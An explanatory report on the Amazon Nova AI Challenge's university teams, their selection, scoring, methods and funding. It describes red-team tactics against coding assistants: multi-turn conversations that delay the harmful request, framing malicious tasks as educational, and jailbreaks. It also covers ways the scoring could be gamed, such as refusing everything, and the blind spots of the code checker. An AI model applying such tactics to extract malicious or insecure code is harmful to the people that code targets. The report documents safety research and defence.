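# The university teams of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge and the funding each received

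## What is the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, and how were its teams chosen?

The Amazon Nova AI Challenge is a yearly competition in which university teams work on the safety of artificial intelligence that writes software. Amazon organises and funds it and picks the teams. The first contest, subtitled Trusted AI, ran from November 2024 to July 2025 with ten teams. The second, Trusted Software Agents, began in February 2026, also with ten teams.

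The challenge concerns large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, including code, to produce a plausible reply to what a user types. Many programmers now ask such a model for a function or a whole file and use the result. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own paper on the first contest, cites industry figures that put the AI-generated share of code at large technology companies at 30% at the time.

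A coding model can give an honest user code with a security hole in it, and the user, who may be a beginner, may not notice. It can also help a dishonest user with a cyberattack, for instance by writing ransomware. In its FAQ for the contest, Amazon called the first risk "vulnerable code generation" and the second "malicious code". The second also included detailed explanations of how to carry out an attack, even without code. The two risks need different remedies. A model can refuse to write ransomware, but it can't refuse every request for a login page because login pages sometimes have security holes, so it has to write them securely.

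Amazon divided the field into five model-developer teams, also called defenders, and five red teams, also called attackers. Each defender team took the same coding model and tried to make it safer without making it less useful. The attackers built automated systems that talked to the resulting assistants and tried to get them to write insecure code or help with an attack.

### Where the contest came from

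The challenge's predecessor was the Alexa Prize, Amazon's series of university contests in conversational AI, with names such as SocialBot, TaskBot and SimBot. Sahai and colleagues thought that rivalry with other universities and access to live data had drawn teams to it. Students could try experimental bots with real Alexa users, whose conversations were far more varied than any fixed test.

The organisers kept the rivalry between teams but replaced live users with the red teams' bots, because members of the public chatting with half-finished coding assistants might have received unsafe answers. The bots simulate users and continually probe the assistants for weaknesses.

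The 2024 calendar was almost the same as the older contest's. Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* gives 6 July 2022 as the opening date for applications, with a November start. Two doctoral students on the Lisbon team had also taken part in TaskBot, which their team won in 2023, according to CMU Portugal, a partnership between Carnegie Mellon University and Portuguese institutions.

The Amazon Nova AI Challenge was called the "Amazon Trusted AI Challenge" when students applied in 2024. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Call for Applications* (2024) invited students to enter under that name. Amazon's landing page used it too that summer and already described the competition as annual. "Nova", the name of Amazon's family of AI models, became part of the title later.

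### How the first contest worked

The challenge consisted of three tournaments and then a finals event. In each full tournament, every attacker faced every defender, making 25 pairings of 200 conversations each, or 5,000 conversations in total. A conversation could include up to five prompts and five replies, so an attacker could start with innocent questions and make the harmful request later, which worked better than asking outright.

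An attacker won a conversation if CodeGuru, Amazon's automatic code checker, found a weakness of at least medium severity in the Python code the assistant had written. If it didn't, three security experts read the conversation, and the attacker won if most of them judged that the assistant had gone along with a malicious request. Otherwise the defender won.

Raw wins would have been easy to game. An assistant that refuses everything is perfectly safe, and an attacker that finds one working trick can repeat it 200 times. The organisers therefore multiplied each attacker's success rate by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were. For defenders they used a much harsher correction:

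Overall score = average defence success rate × (utility ÷ 100)⁴

Utility is the assistant's performance on harmless tasks as a percentage of the original model's, capped at 100. Because the score uses the fourth power of utility, losing utility lowers it sharply. In the first tournament, in January 2025, one defender stopped 87.1% of attacks but kept only about 75% of its utility, which reduced its score to 27.06. It finished behind an assistant that stopped only 50.3% of attacks but kept its utility intact.

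Defenders and attackers had separate rankings. The organisers shuffled the teams' identities in each tournament so no team knew which opponent it was facing. After the first tournament, the attackers complained that 200 conversations were too few to learn a defender's habits, and from the second tournament on they got another 200 unscored conversations per pairing before the scored ones.

Rankings changed a lot between tournaments. Sahai and colleagues attribute this to defenders training on the previous round's data, so the more successful an attack had been, the more likely defenders were to be ready for it in the next round. A team's placing in a single tournament is therefore weak evidence of how good its system was compared with the others. The published leaderboards also omit team names, which makes placings hard to trace to particular teams.

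Four attackers and four defenders went on to the finals. The first round was another automated tournament, which is presumably why Amazon (2025) mentioned four tournaments when it announced the teams, while the organisers' paper lists three plus finals. In the second round, eight expert judges worked in pairs to attack the assistants by hand and assess how useful they were. They also rated a random sample of the automated attacks on subjective criteria such as novelty. The judges then met, consulted the first-round leaderboard, and chose the winners and runners-up without using a formula. In an interview after the finals, a member of the Czech Technical University team said that Amazon had not yet released the detailed evaluation scores.

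### Applying in 2024

Amazon's official rules for the first contest set out the steps from application to the first day of work. The dates were approximate, and Amazon could change them.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Applications open | 8 July 2024 |
| Applications close | 1 September 2024 |
| Amazon's review begins | 2 September 2024 |
| Notification and onboarding begin | 16 September 2024 |
| Bootcamp | 18 November 2024 |
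| Teams start building | 21 November 2024 |

Entrants had to be full-time undergraduate or postgraduate students at an accredited university and stay enrolled full time until the contest ended. They also had to be legal adults where they lived. The rules excluded anyone subject to US export controls or sanctions, along with universities in and citizens of Cuba, Iran, Syria, North Korea, Sudan and three Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine. Amazon's staff, interns and contractors could not enter, nor could their immediate families or anyone they lived with.

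All members of a team had to come from one university, and no student could join two teams. Amazon's FAQ set no minimum or maximum team size. Each team also needed a faculty advisor, a full-time employee of the university who would act as its official representative. The rules refer to one advisor, but the FAQ allowed up to two.

One student, the team's leader, submitted the application through the website of YouNoodle, a company that runs application portals. It had to contain:

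- names, contact details, résumés and short biographies of all the members
- proof that each of them was enrolled
- the name and contact details of the faculty advisor

Every student and the advisor then had to accept an invitation on the site before the deadline for the application to be complete. Teams could not revise an application after submitting it. The rules' list of application contents, which is explicitly not exhaustive, doesn't include a research proposal, but applicants clearly had to submit one. In the FAQ, Amazon told applicants to give enough detail for it to evaluate "your proposal", and three of the four selection criteria make no sense without one.

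Each team could apply to build an assistant, to attack the assistants, or for either role. If a team selected both, Amazon assigned its role.

A panel of experts within Amazon read the applications. The published criteria were:

1. how much the work might add to the science
2. how sound the approach was technically
3. how new the idea was
4. whether the team could carry out its plan

The process resembled a research-grant review, which usually has these same headings. Applicants faced no qualifying round and did not need a working system, so Amazon judged plans and the people behind them. The rules gave Amazon "sole discretion" over selection and eligibility, and applicants had no way to check that it followed the results of its review. The rules also provided for "up to" ten teams, so Amazon could have taken fewer.

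When Amazon announced the ten teams, Michael Johnston, the Amazon scientist who oversaw the technical side of the challenge, said that the choice had been difficult and that the successful teams had to bring a wide range of unique and practical ideas. They needed that range because each team would face five different opponents who would keep changing their systems, and a proposal built on one clever trick would soon have stopped working.

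Amazon notified the chosen teams by email and invited them to the bootcamp planned for its Seattle headquarters. It expected each team to send its faculty advisor and at least one student. Each team's university had to sign the paperwork for its $250,000 research grant before the team could start.

### Ninety proposals, not ninety universities

Amazon says it reviewed "over 90 proposals" for the ten places, so roughly one in nine, or slightly fewer, succeeded. CMU Portugal says the Lisbon team's proposal was one of ten selected from 90 applicants.

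The Czech university wrote that its team was "competing against more than 90 universities from around the world". That figure almost certainly counts proposals, not universities. Amazon's rules let one university submit several applications, provided that the teams shared no students or advisor. Since every team had to come from a single university, 90 proposals can represent at most 90 universities, and probably represent fewer. The ten teams that Amazon chose came from ten different universities, eight in the United States, one in Portugal and one in the Czech Republic. "Competing" is also an exaggeration, because the eighty or so unsuccessful applicants never entered a tournament, and the Czech team's rivals for its prize were the four other defending teams.

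Only Amazon knows how many universities applied. It has not named the rejected applicants, published any scores, or explained how it weighed the four criteria. It also has not reported how many teams applied for each role, so the overall one-in-nine rate may not reflect the odds for either role. If most applicants wanted to build assistants, for example, a place among the attackers was easier to get.

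The reasons for the role assignments are also not public, including which of the ten teams applied for one role and which let Amazon decide. Two universities switched roles for the second contest. Carnegie Mellon went from building to attacking, and NOVA in Lisbon went from attacking to building. They may have asked to switch, or Amazon may have moved them.

### The 2026 call

Applications for the second contest opened on 10 November 2025 and closed on 7 December, giving teams four weeks to apply, down from eight the year before. The task also grew, from assistants that answer coding questions in a chat to agents that plan and carry out a series of steps on their own to add features and fixes to whole web applications. The red teams then look for exploitable vulnerabilities in those applications. Each side also builds simulated users. The defenders' simulated users try to sneak vulnerabilities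 in, while the attackers' represent harmless people who want the job done.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a scholarly society, circulated the invitation. ACL's *Call for Proposals* (2025) specifies the paperwork in more detail than the 2024 rules did. Teams had to submit a two-page description of their technical approach and a second document on the team and its skills. They could now have up to three faculty advisors, on the reasoning that few professors know both language models and security. Teams could again apply for either role or both.

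A panel of Amazon scientists and security experts was to rank the applications on the innovation and novelty of the approach and the team's capability to execute it. In the official rules for 2026, Amazon lists three criteria: technical merit, novelty and ability to execute. It no longer lists "potential scientific contribution to the field", which came first in 2024. Amazon has not explained the change. It may reflect a turn from science towards engineering, which would fit the new task, but the remaining criteria are broad enough for reviewers to reward scientific promise anyway. Amazon kept its sole discretion, and universities could still send more than one team.

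Amazon has not published a count of applications for 2026, only that the applicants came from the United States, Portugal, the Czech Republic, South Korea and Taiwan (Amazon, 2026). The only public figure comes from Dongwon Lee, the advisor of Penn State's team, who is quoted in *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Fetzer, 2026) as saying that Amazon chose the team's proposal "from hundreds of applications worldwide". If that is right, there were at least 200 applications and fewer than one in twenty succeeded. Some caution seems wise, because Lee gives no source for the number. It would also mean that applications had at least roughly doubled in a year, with half the time to apply, and that all of them came from those five countries.

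Amazon's list shows that the ten selected teams came from three countries, the same three as in the first contest. Czech Technical University's *Team Alquist from CIIRC CTU once again ranks among the best* gives the number as five. Teams from South Korea and Taiwan applied, but none were selected.

The new teams met in Seattle for their bootcamp from 2 to 4 February 2026. At the time, Amazon planned to hold the finals in September and announce the winners in October. It has since moved the finals to November and the announcement to a summit in December 2026.

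## Which teams built the coding assistants, and who led them?

Four American universities and one in Prague built coding assistants for the 2025 contest.

| Team | University | Faculty advisor | Student lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PurpCorn-PLAN | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Gang Wang | – | Winner |
| AlquistCoder | Czech Technical University in Prague | Jan Šedivý | Ondřej Kobza | Runner-up |
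| Purpl3pwn3rs | Carnegie Mellon University | – | Atharva Naik | Finalist |
| LionCoders | Columbia University | – | Yangruibo Ding | Finalist |
| HokieTokie | Virginia Tech | Ruoxi Jia | – | Not among the finalists |

Amazon or the team's university confirms every name in the table. Each team had to have an advisor and a leader, so a dash means the name is unconfirmed.

Amazon Science's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025) announced the winner and runner-up but did not rank the other finalists. *Team AlquistCoder Advances to the Finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), a post by AIC FEE CTU, the artificial intelligence centre at the Czech university's Faculty of Electrical Engineering, lists all the defending finalists. HokieTokie is the only defending team not on the list.

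### What the teams were allowed to build

All five teams started from the Prize LLM, a coding model that Amazon made for the contest. It had 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had been trained to follow instructions, but not for safety. In Virginia Tech's tests, it produced code for 77% of plainly malicious requests.

Amazon required each team to use its own version of the Prize LLM to write the answer. Any other models in the system could have a combined total of at most 800 million parameters, so no team could use a larger model for the difficult work. Each reply had to arrive within 45 seconds and contain no more than 800 tokens (words or pieces of words). Teams could pass a conversation through several versions of the Prize LLM in sequence, but they could not generate several answers in parallel and pick the best. They could use commercial models to prepare training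 data but not during a match.

These limits probably explain why the assistants resemble each other. Three of the five used a chain of specialised copies of the Prize LLM, and all five teams trained theirs on examples written by other language models.

### The five assistants

The winning team, PurpCorn-PLAN, relied mostly on training. Its students first trained a 32-billion-parameter model, PurpCode-R1, to reason about the safety of a request before answering it, and then trained the Prize LLM. The larger model could not compete, so it presumably served to work out the method or to supply training data. The students also built automatic graders, which they called oracles, for safety, usefulness and formatting. The oracles helped produce good examples for the model to imitate and supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the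 ones that score well. Because the reward covered both safety and usefulness, the model could not score well by refusing everything. The team attacked its own model with known automated methods and brought in outside red teams. Simple text filters checked the model's inputs and outputs, for example for code in languages other than Python.

Two members of the Illinois team, computer science professor Wang and doctoral student Hadjer Benkraouda, are researchers at the ACTION Institute, an American institute for AI and cybersecurity. Wang told Amazon that the team had worked on AI safety before, but never with a powerful real-world model.

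The AlquistCoder team came from two parts of the Czech Technical University. The paper *AlquistCoder* lists four authors from the university's institute of informatics, robotics and cybernetics (Ondřej Kobza, Adam Černý, Ivan Dostál and Jan Šedivý) and three from the Faculty of Electrical Engineering (Maria Rigaki, Sebastian Garcia and Muris Sladić, a security researcher). The photo caption in AIC FEE CTU's *CTU's Team AlquistCoder Places Second in Amazon Nova AI Challenge Finals* identifies Šedivý as faculty advisor and Kobza as team leader. Garcia may have been a second advisor, since Amazon allowed two, but the paper gives only the authors' departments, not their roles.

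The Czech assistant first sorted each request as benign, malicious or borderline, and gave the main model different instructions for each category. A second check followed the model's answer, and if the answer looked unsafe, the system could generate one replacement. The team trained the model on mostly synthetic examples, including pairs of better and worse answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), and built a chat interface so that people could test the assistant by hand.

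The team continued this work after the contest. In *AlquistCoder*, a journal article with a different subtitle, Kobza, Černý and colleagues (2026) describe a 3.8-billion-parameter version that they built from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Amazon had restricted the Prize LLM to the contest, so a model for use elsewhere had to be built from a different one.

Carnegie Mellon's team, Purpl3pwn3rs, combined expertise in software engineering, human–computer interaction and, most of all, machine learning, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge teams*. Naik, the student lead, told Amazon that the team had generally worked with smaller datasets and had not had the chance to train large language models. He also said that the tournaments pushed students to test ideas quickly and not spend too long on one solution.

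The team borrowed the psychological distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking. A light filter caught obviously malicious requests, and a "deliberative moderator" reasoned about whether the rest met a written safety specification. A third component reviewed and repaired the code, and simple pattern matching dealt with some of the remaining flaws. The team trained the repair model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined another language model's assessment with results from CodeGuru, the automatic checker Amazon used to score the matches. The team's paper, *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, reports a defence success rate of 86.6%.

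It is less clear who led LionCoders at Columbia. Amazon Science's *Team LionCoders* names Yangruibo Ding, then a fifth-year doctoral student working on language models for code, as team leader. But the team's paper credits one of its seven authors as project lead, and Ding is not among them, so someone else had taken charge of at least part of the work by the time the team wrote it up. The first author is Jinjun Peng, a second-year doctoral student when Amazon's profile appeared. The paper also credits faculty advisors, probably including Junfeng Yang, a Columbia computer science professor and the last author.

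In *SECURELION*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues replayed 5,000 attack turns from the third tournament to measure what the components of Columbia's assistant, SecureLion, contributed. The original Prize LLM gave malicious content in 942 of them. Safety training alone lowered that to 642, and making the model reason about the user's intent before answering lowered it to 523. An output guard, which read only the answer and not the request, brought the figure down to 200. The guard helped most when an attacker had convinced the first model that a harmful task was educational, because the guard never saw the attacker's story and so could not be misled by it directly.

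SecureLion's last component, a "fixer", rewrote insecure code. One version removed 82.55% of the vulnerabilities but often broke the program, lowering the score on coding tasks with automatic tests from 52.45 to 34.37. The students then added examples of safe code that the fixer had to leave unchanged, which raised the coding score to 48.56 but reduced the share of vulnerabilities removed to 75.93%.

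Overall, SecureLion gave 76.6% fewer insecure replies than the original model. However, a replay is easier than a match because the recorded attacker can't react to the new system. The team also used a language model to judge malicious content, whereas Amazon used human experts, and it counted single turns instead of whole conversations. For these reasons, the figure can't be compared with the tournament scores.

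Peng and colleagues also tested CodeGuru itself. It reported 2,120 vulnerabilities when they submitted 48,441 Python files one by one, but 668 when they submitted the same files in a single archive. It could also miss a flaw if the line that imports the relevant library was absent. This matters for every defender because teams trained their models to satisfy CodeGuru, and code that satisfies it may still be insecure.

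HokieTokie put most of its effort into data. *Data is All You Need (Almost)* (Zeng, Dabas and colleagues, 2025) describes about 117,000 training examples: 55,374 to preserve general usefulness, 45,239 to teach secure coding and 16,695 to teach refusal. In each round of data collection, the team attacked its latest model, gathered the failures and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet repair the code. It then ran CodeGuru on the result and repeated the repair if necessary. Jia, the team's advisor, is an assistant professor. Yi Zeng is the paper's first author, but the paper doesn't assign roles.

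The Virginia Tech students found that models that were good at refusing malicious requests tended to be worse at writing secure code, and vice versa, so they trained a separate model for each task. The refusal expert processed each request first and generated up to 100 tokens. If these included a word such as "sorry" or "cannot", the system sent a fixed refusal. Otherwise, the secure-coding expert generated the answer. This test is rather crude, since a helpful reply with "cannot" in its opening lines would also trigger a refusal, but the finished system seldom refused harmless requests in the team's own tests.

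The model that HokieTokie trained for the second tournament gave code in response to only 2.2% of single malicious requests, but in 62.7% of the team's multi-turn attacks. The two-expert system, which the team entered in the third tournament, cut the multi-turn figure to 34%. The system scored 73.8% on HumanEval, a public test of Python programming, down from 94% for the team's first model. Zeng and colleagues conclude that better data helped more than additional training methods such as DPO.

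### How a safe assistant could lose

For the defender that stopped 87.1% of attacks in the first tournament, the scoring formula worked out like this:

87.10 × (74.66 ÷ 100)⁴ = 87.10 × 0.3107 = 27.06

The team gave up a quarter of its utility and lost more than two thirds of its score, finishing fourth of five. If Amazon had multiplied the success rate by utility, the team would have scored 65.03 and come third. Under the actual formula, it would have needed a utility of about 87 to match the third-placed team.

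Amazon measured utility with several sets of harmless tasks:

- questions about cybersecurity, such as what types of malware exist
- short programming problems with automatic tests
- more realistic programming jobs, such as accessing a database
- examples contributed by the attacking teams

Amazon capped the score on each set at 100 before averaging, so teams got no credit for improving on the original model, and a gain on one set could not offset a loss on another. In Columbia's own evaluation, SecureLion beat the Prize LLM by almost eight points on the programming problems, which would have counted the same as a tie under Amazon's scoring.

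The harmless tasks became harder during the contest. After the second tournament, Amazon began to disguise some of them with attackers' tricks, so that an assistant that refused anything resembling an attack would lose utility. Other tasks opened with a malicious request and then moved on to an innocent one. An assistant that answered a malicious request with any code, even harmless code, lost the conversation, so Columbia removed code from all its training examples of refusals.

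By the third tournament the defenders had largely learned to keep their utility, with four of the five scoring about 99 and the other 95.33. Malicious requests had also become much less productive for the attackers. CodeGuru's findings accounted for about 62% of the attackers' successes in the first tournament and 85% in the third, excluding failed conversations. Amazon says this is because secure and insecure code can be very hard for a model to tell apart.

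### Matching the teams to the scores

The teams' own statements identify a few rows in Amazon's anonymous score tables. Zeng and colleagues report that HokieTokie came second in the first tournament and first in the second. AIC FEE CTU says that AlquistCoder led the last round before the finals, presumably the third tournament. Carnegie Mellon's 86.6% exactly matches the runner-up's success rate in the second tournament, so that row is probably Purpl3pwn3rs, although the match could be a coincidence.

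| Tournament | Place | Team | Defence success | Utility | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2nd | HokieTokie | 75.10 | 91.91 | 53.58 |
| Second | 1st | HokieTokie | 79.2 | 100.0 | 79.2 |
| Second | 2nd | Probably Purpl3pwn3rs | 86.6 | 97.45 | 78.11 |
| Third | 1st | AlquistCoder | 85.4 | 99.02 | 82.12 |

If the Carnegie Mellon match is right, HokieTokie won the second tournament only because of the utility rule. Its rival stopped 7.4 percentage points more of the attacks but lost by just over one point overall because it had given up 2.55 points of utility.

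The margin in the third tournament may have been even smaller. The third-placed defender had 119 conversations marked as failures, apparently for technical reasons, and Amazon counted them as losses. Without them, its overall score would have been about 82.1, almost the same as the leader's.

HokieTokie didn't reach the finals, which is odd for a team that had come second and then first. Zeng and colleagues don't give its place in the third tournament, and Amazon doesn't explain in its paper how it picked the four finalists. Perhaps HokieTokie came last in that round and the other four went through, but this is a guess. A leading defender might slip because, according to Amazon, defenders that did badly had more successful attacks to train on before the next round.

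None of the rows can be confidently matched to PurpCorn-PLAN. It won by the judges' decision at the finals, so the earlier tables can't show how far ahead of AlquistCoder it was or whether it had led before.

### The builders of 2026

The model-developer teams in the second contest are PurpCorn, AlquistCoder, BlueTWIZ, BruinWeb, and Slugs and Roses. PurpCorn, the defending champion, is from Illinois, and AlquistCoder again represents the Czech Technical University. BlueTWIZ is from NOVA in Lisbon, which competed in 2025 as the attacking team RedTWIZ. Judging by their names, BruinWeb is probably from the University of California, Los Angeles, whose teams are the Bruins, and Slugs and Roses from the University of California, Santa Cruz, whose mascot is a banana slug.

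Because the task is now to change whole web applications, the returning builders can't simply enter their 2025 systems again.

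## Which teams attacked the assistants, and who led them?

The five red teams of 2025 came from four American universities and one in Lisbon.

| Team | University | Faculty advisor | Student lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PurCL | Purdue University | Xiangyu Zhang | Xiangzhe Xu and Guangyu Shen | Winner |
| RedTWIZ | NOVA School of Science and Technology, Lisbon | David Semedo and João Magalhães | Diogo Silva | Runner-up |
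| SaFoLab | University of Wisconsin–Madison | Chaowei Xiao | Xiaogeng Liu | Finalist |
| ASTRO | University of Texas at Dallas | – | – | Finalist |
| CapitalAI | University of California, Davis | – | – | Not among the finalists |

A dash again means the name is unconfirmed. Amazon Science did not rank SaFoLab and ASTRO. The source for their places in the finals is the same AI Center FEE CTU list used for the defenders.

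### The attackers of 2025

PurCL consisted of nine doctoral students in computer science. Its two leaders were Xu, who worked on software security and program analysis (ways to work out how a program behaves), and Shen, who worked on AI safety. Purdue University's *Purdue CS team earns recognition in Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes two subgroups. Siyuan Cheng led an in-house red team, which developed or reproduced more than 17 testing techniques, and Zian Su led an in-house blue team, which built simulated defences to test them against. This was a sensible way to prepare because the attackers had few chances to talk to the real assistants.

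The remaining members were Hanxi Guo, Lu Yan, Xuan Chen, Jiasheng Jiang and Xiaolong Jin. Some of the students had done similar work before, according to Amazon Science's *Team PurCL*. Cheng had led a team in a 2023 contest on finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. Guo led Purdue's entry in a generative AI contest run by the US standards institute NIST, where it came second of more than 15 teams at defending and in the top three at attacking. Jiang's vulnerability detector had found hundreds of flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel.

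The team's stated aim was to make coding models safer by uncovering their vulnerabilities systematically. Shen compared the work to crash-testing cars.

Amazon Science lists Xiangyu Zhang as PurCL's only faculty advisor. Zhang's research group builds tools for detecting backdoors and software vulnerabilities. Purdue University also credits Chengpeng Wang, a postdoctoral researcher, and Zhuo Zhang, a former Purdue postdoc who was an assistant professor at Columbia by August 2025. Amazon allowed at most two faculty advisors, so at least one of the three must have helped informally.

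After the win, Xiangyu Zhang told Amazon Science that academic red teams often can't test high-performing models, and that Amazon had given his team systems and settings that "mirrored real-world stakes". That description is a little generous, since PurCL's opponents were student-built assistants based on the Prize LLM, not commercial products. But unlike a fixed test set, they could defend against attacks.

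RedTWIZ had eight students and two advisors, Semedo and Magalhães, who are computer science professors in Lisbon. NOVA LINCS (2025), the research centre where both advisors work, lists the students as Diogo Silva, Rafael Ferreira, Diogo Tavares, João Soares, Artur Horal, Iago Paulo, Daniel Pina and Henrique Paz. The team said it aimed to test models in conversations that adapt to the models' replies.

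NOVA FCT (2025), as the Lisbon school calls itself in Portuguese, describes Silva, Ferreira and Tavares as members of the existing team and the other five as "new key additions". The existing team had built an assistant for manual tasks for Amazon's TaskBot contest, so it knew the company's contests well, but its experience was in building helpful assistants rather than attacking them. It took second place in 2022 and won in 2023, according to CMU Portugal, of which Magalhães is national co-director.

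Silva and Tavares were doctoral students in language technologies, supervised by Magalhães. Both students had spent research periods at the Language Technologies Institute of Carnegie Mellon, whose team was one of their opponents.

SaFoLab was smaller, with five students. Its leader, Xiaogeng Liu, was a second-year doctoral student who studied jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the material a model reads. Amazon Science's *Team SaFoLab* lists four other members. Jiongxiao Wang worked on the poisoning of training data. Yingzi Ma, a first-year doctoral student, worked on models that handle images and video as well as text. Hao Wu, also in the first year of a doctorate, studied technical and social ways to reduce the abuse of language models. Jingyu Huang was a third-year undergraduate.

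The Wisconsin team wanted to combine established testing strategies in one framework that would keep producing new ones. Its advisor, Chaowei Xiao, is an assistant professor who works on the security of language model systems.

ASTRO also reached the finals. According to Amazon Science, the team aimed to find vulnerabilities in code-generating models and create new benchmarks for them. The names of its advisor and student leader are unconfirmed.

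The same is true of CapitalAI at Davis. The team planned to automate the search for weaknesses and described its mission as making AI tools capable and resilient. It was the only red team that missed the finals.

CapitalAI may have missed the finals without having the worst tournament scores. NOVA LINCS reports that the choice of finalists depended on tournament performance, research papers and presentations. According to AI Center FEE CTU, AlquistCoder's first place in the last round sent it straight to the finals. Perhaps the winner on each side qualified automatically and the other teams competed on all three criteria. That would make HokieTokie's absence less odd, since a weak third round, paper or presentation could have kept it out despite its strong start.

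### The attackers of 2026

For the second contest, the red teams had to find exploitable flaws in web applications that the developers' agents had modified.

| Team | University | Faculty advisor | Student leads | Evidence that it is a red team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PurCL | Purdue University | Xiangyu Zhang | Xiangzhe Xu and Jinyao Guo | Team's stated aim |
| Jay'lBreak | Johns Hopkins University | – | – | Place in Amazon's list |
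| TeamSecLab | Ohio State University | – | – | Team's stated aim |
| Pr1smCode | Carnegie Mellon University | – | – | Place in Amazon's list |
| Lion-0xA | Penn State University | Dongwon Lee | Mohammed Toufikuzzaman and Tianrong Zhang | University's announcement |

The table has no results because none of the five had a confirmed placing as of 5 December 2026.

PurCL returned with eight students, five of them from the winning team: Xu, Su, Cheng, Hanxi Guo and Jiang. Shen is not on the 2026 roster. Jinyao Guo has joined Xu as co-leader, and his experience suits the new task. According to Amazon Science, auditing systems he worked on have found more than 500 bugs in open-source projects and in code from Uber and Microsoft. The other newcomers are Yifei Gao, who works on program repair and has competed in hacking contests, and Yunshu Mao, who studies logical reasoning in language models.

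Jay'lBreak's name seems to combine "jailbreak" with the blue jay, the mascot of Johns Hopkins, which would suit an attacking team better than a defending one. The team's members and specific plans are unconfirmed.

Ohio State's TeamSecLab wants to test complex web applications automatically. The team told Amazon Science that it would focus on vulnerabilities that arise when several steps or parts of the code interact, which checking one file at a time could easily miss. Its advisor and leaders are unconfirmed.

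The members and aims of Carnegie Mellon's team, Pr1smCode, have not been confirmed. It's unclear whether Atharva Naik or anyone else from the university's 2025 team is involved.

Lion-0xA's advisor, Lee, is a professor and the interim head of Penn State's Department of Privacy and Security Informatics. Fetzer lists ten students on the team: six doctoral, two master's and two undergraduate. The leaders are Toufikuzzaman, a second-year doctoral student in computer science and engineering, and Zhang, a fourth-year doctoral student in informatics. The other members are Chaewan Chun, Durva Dev, Owen Dransfield, Ali Al Lawati, Jason Lucas, Tanishka Mali, Jiaxi Yang and Maguire Younes. Lee said that the students had expertise in adversarial machine learning, cybersecurity and language processing, and that they had won major security competitions.

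Of the two leaders, Toufikuzzaman hopes that the team's systems will become practical tools for penetration testing, in which security experts attack a system with its owner's permission. Zhang wants to look beyond security and study how people can use coding assistants more effectively. This interest is relevant to the 2026 challenge because the red teams also have to simulate harmless users.

When Fetzer called Lion-0xA one of "10 global finalists" in a February 2026 article, six tournament rounds were still to come, so the phrase can only mean that Amazon had selected the team. Amazon also writes the name as "Lion-x0a", but Penn State's spelling is probably right, since programmers put "0x" in front of hexadecimal numbers, and 0xA is ten. The team's only connection with Columbia's LionCoders is that both universities have lions as mascots.

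### The two line-ups compared

Amazon announced the 2026 teams as "two returning champions and eight new teams". The champions are Illinois and Purdue, but three of the other eight universities had also competed in 2025.

| University | 2025 team | 2026 team |
|---|---|---|
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | PurpCorn-PLAN, developer, winner | PurpCorn, developer |
| Czech Technical University in Prague | AlquistCoder, developer, runner-up | AlquistCoder, developer |
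| Purdue University | PurCL, red team, winner | PurCL, red team |
| NOVA School of Science and Technology | RedTWIZ, red team, runner-up | BlueTWIZ, developer |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Purpl3pwn3rs, developer, finalist | Pr1smCode, red team |

Amazon may have counted every team as new unless it had won the first contest. Counting only teams with new names doesn't give eight new teams either, because AlquistCoder, which had been runner-up, kept its name. Five universities returned and five were new: UCLA, UC Santa Cruz, Johns Hopkins, Ohio State and Penn State. They replaced Columbia, Virginia Tech, Wisconsin–Madison, UT Dallas and UC Davis.

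All four universities that won prizes in 2025 came back, and the two that had missed the finals did not. Success in the first contest may have helped a team's application, since Amazon judged applicants partly on their ability to carry out their plans. But successful teams may also have been more eager to apply again, and it is unknown whether any of the five universities that did not return had applied.

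Carnegie Mellon and NOVA almost certainly changed sides between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, Amazon listed Carnegie Mellon among the model developers and NOVA among the red teams. For 2026, the main evidence is the order of the teams in Amazon's announcement. Santa Cruz, which says it is building agents that write secure code, is listed fifth. Ohio State and Penn State, both confirmed attackers, are eighth and tenth. If Amazon grouped the teams by role, with five on each side, then NOVA, listed second, must be a developer and Carnegie Mellon, listed ninth, a red team. The NOVA team's change of name from RedTWIZ to BlueTWIZ also suggests a switch, as blue is the usual colour for defenders in cybersecurity.

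The swap left Purdue as the only university to attack in both contests, while Illinois and the Czech Technical University were the only ones to defend in both. The attackers from the two years are hard to compare because four of the five red teams in 2026 came from universities that had not attacked in 2025, and because the task changed.

Each contest had eight American universities, one Portuguese and one Czech. The Czech Technical University mistakenly said the 2026 teams came from five countries, an error that probably began in Amazon's publicity. On the day of the main announcement, Amazon also published a companion post, which the regional quantum research network NWQuantum republished as *Engaging the AI community through building, research, and shared learning*. The post refers to "ten university teams from five countries", apparently confusing the teams with the applicants.

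## What did each team receive, and on what terms?

Each team in the first contest received $250,000 in cash for its university and free use of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The students on the four best teams also won prize money. In return, every team had to publish its methods and let Amazon use what the team built.

### The $250,000 grant

The $250,000 for each team was a restricted research grant, which a university may spend only on an agreed purpose. Amazon called it a "sponsorship" in its publicity and a "stipend" in its rules. Under the 2024 rules, Amazon paid the grant to the university, not to the team or any student, and chose the number of instalments. Every team's grant was the same size, regardless of how many students were on the team.

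Amazon intended the money to support two full-time students, or the equivalent, for the length of the contest, plus one month of the faculty advisor's salary. The university could take up to 35% for administrative fees. If it took the maximum, the grant divided like this:

Fees: $250,000 × 0.35 = $87,500

Left for the team's work: $250,000 − $87,500 = $162,500

The cap on overheads is less strict than it appears. Universities often express overheads as a percentage of direct research costs, and on that basis the cap is about 54% (87,500 ÷ 162,500). The amount each university took for overheads is unconfirmed.

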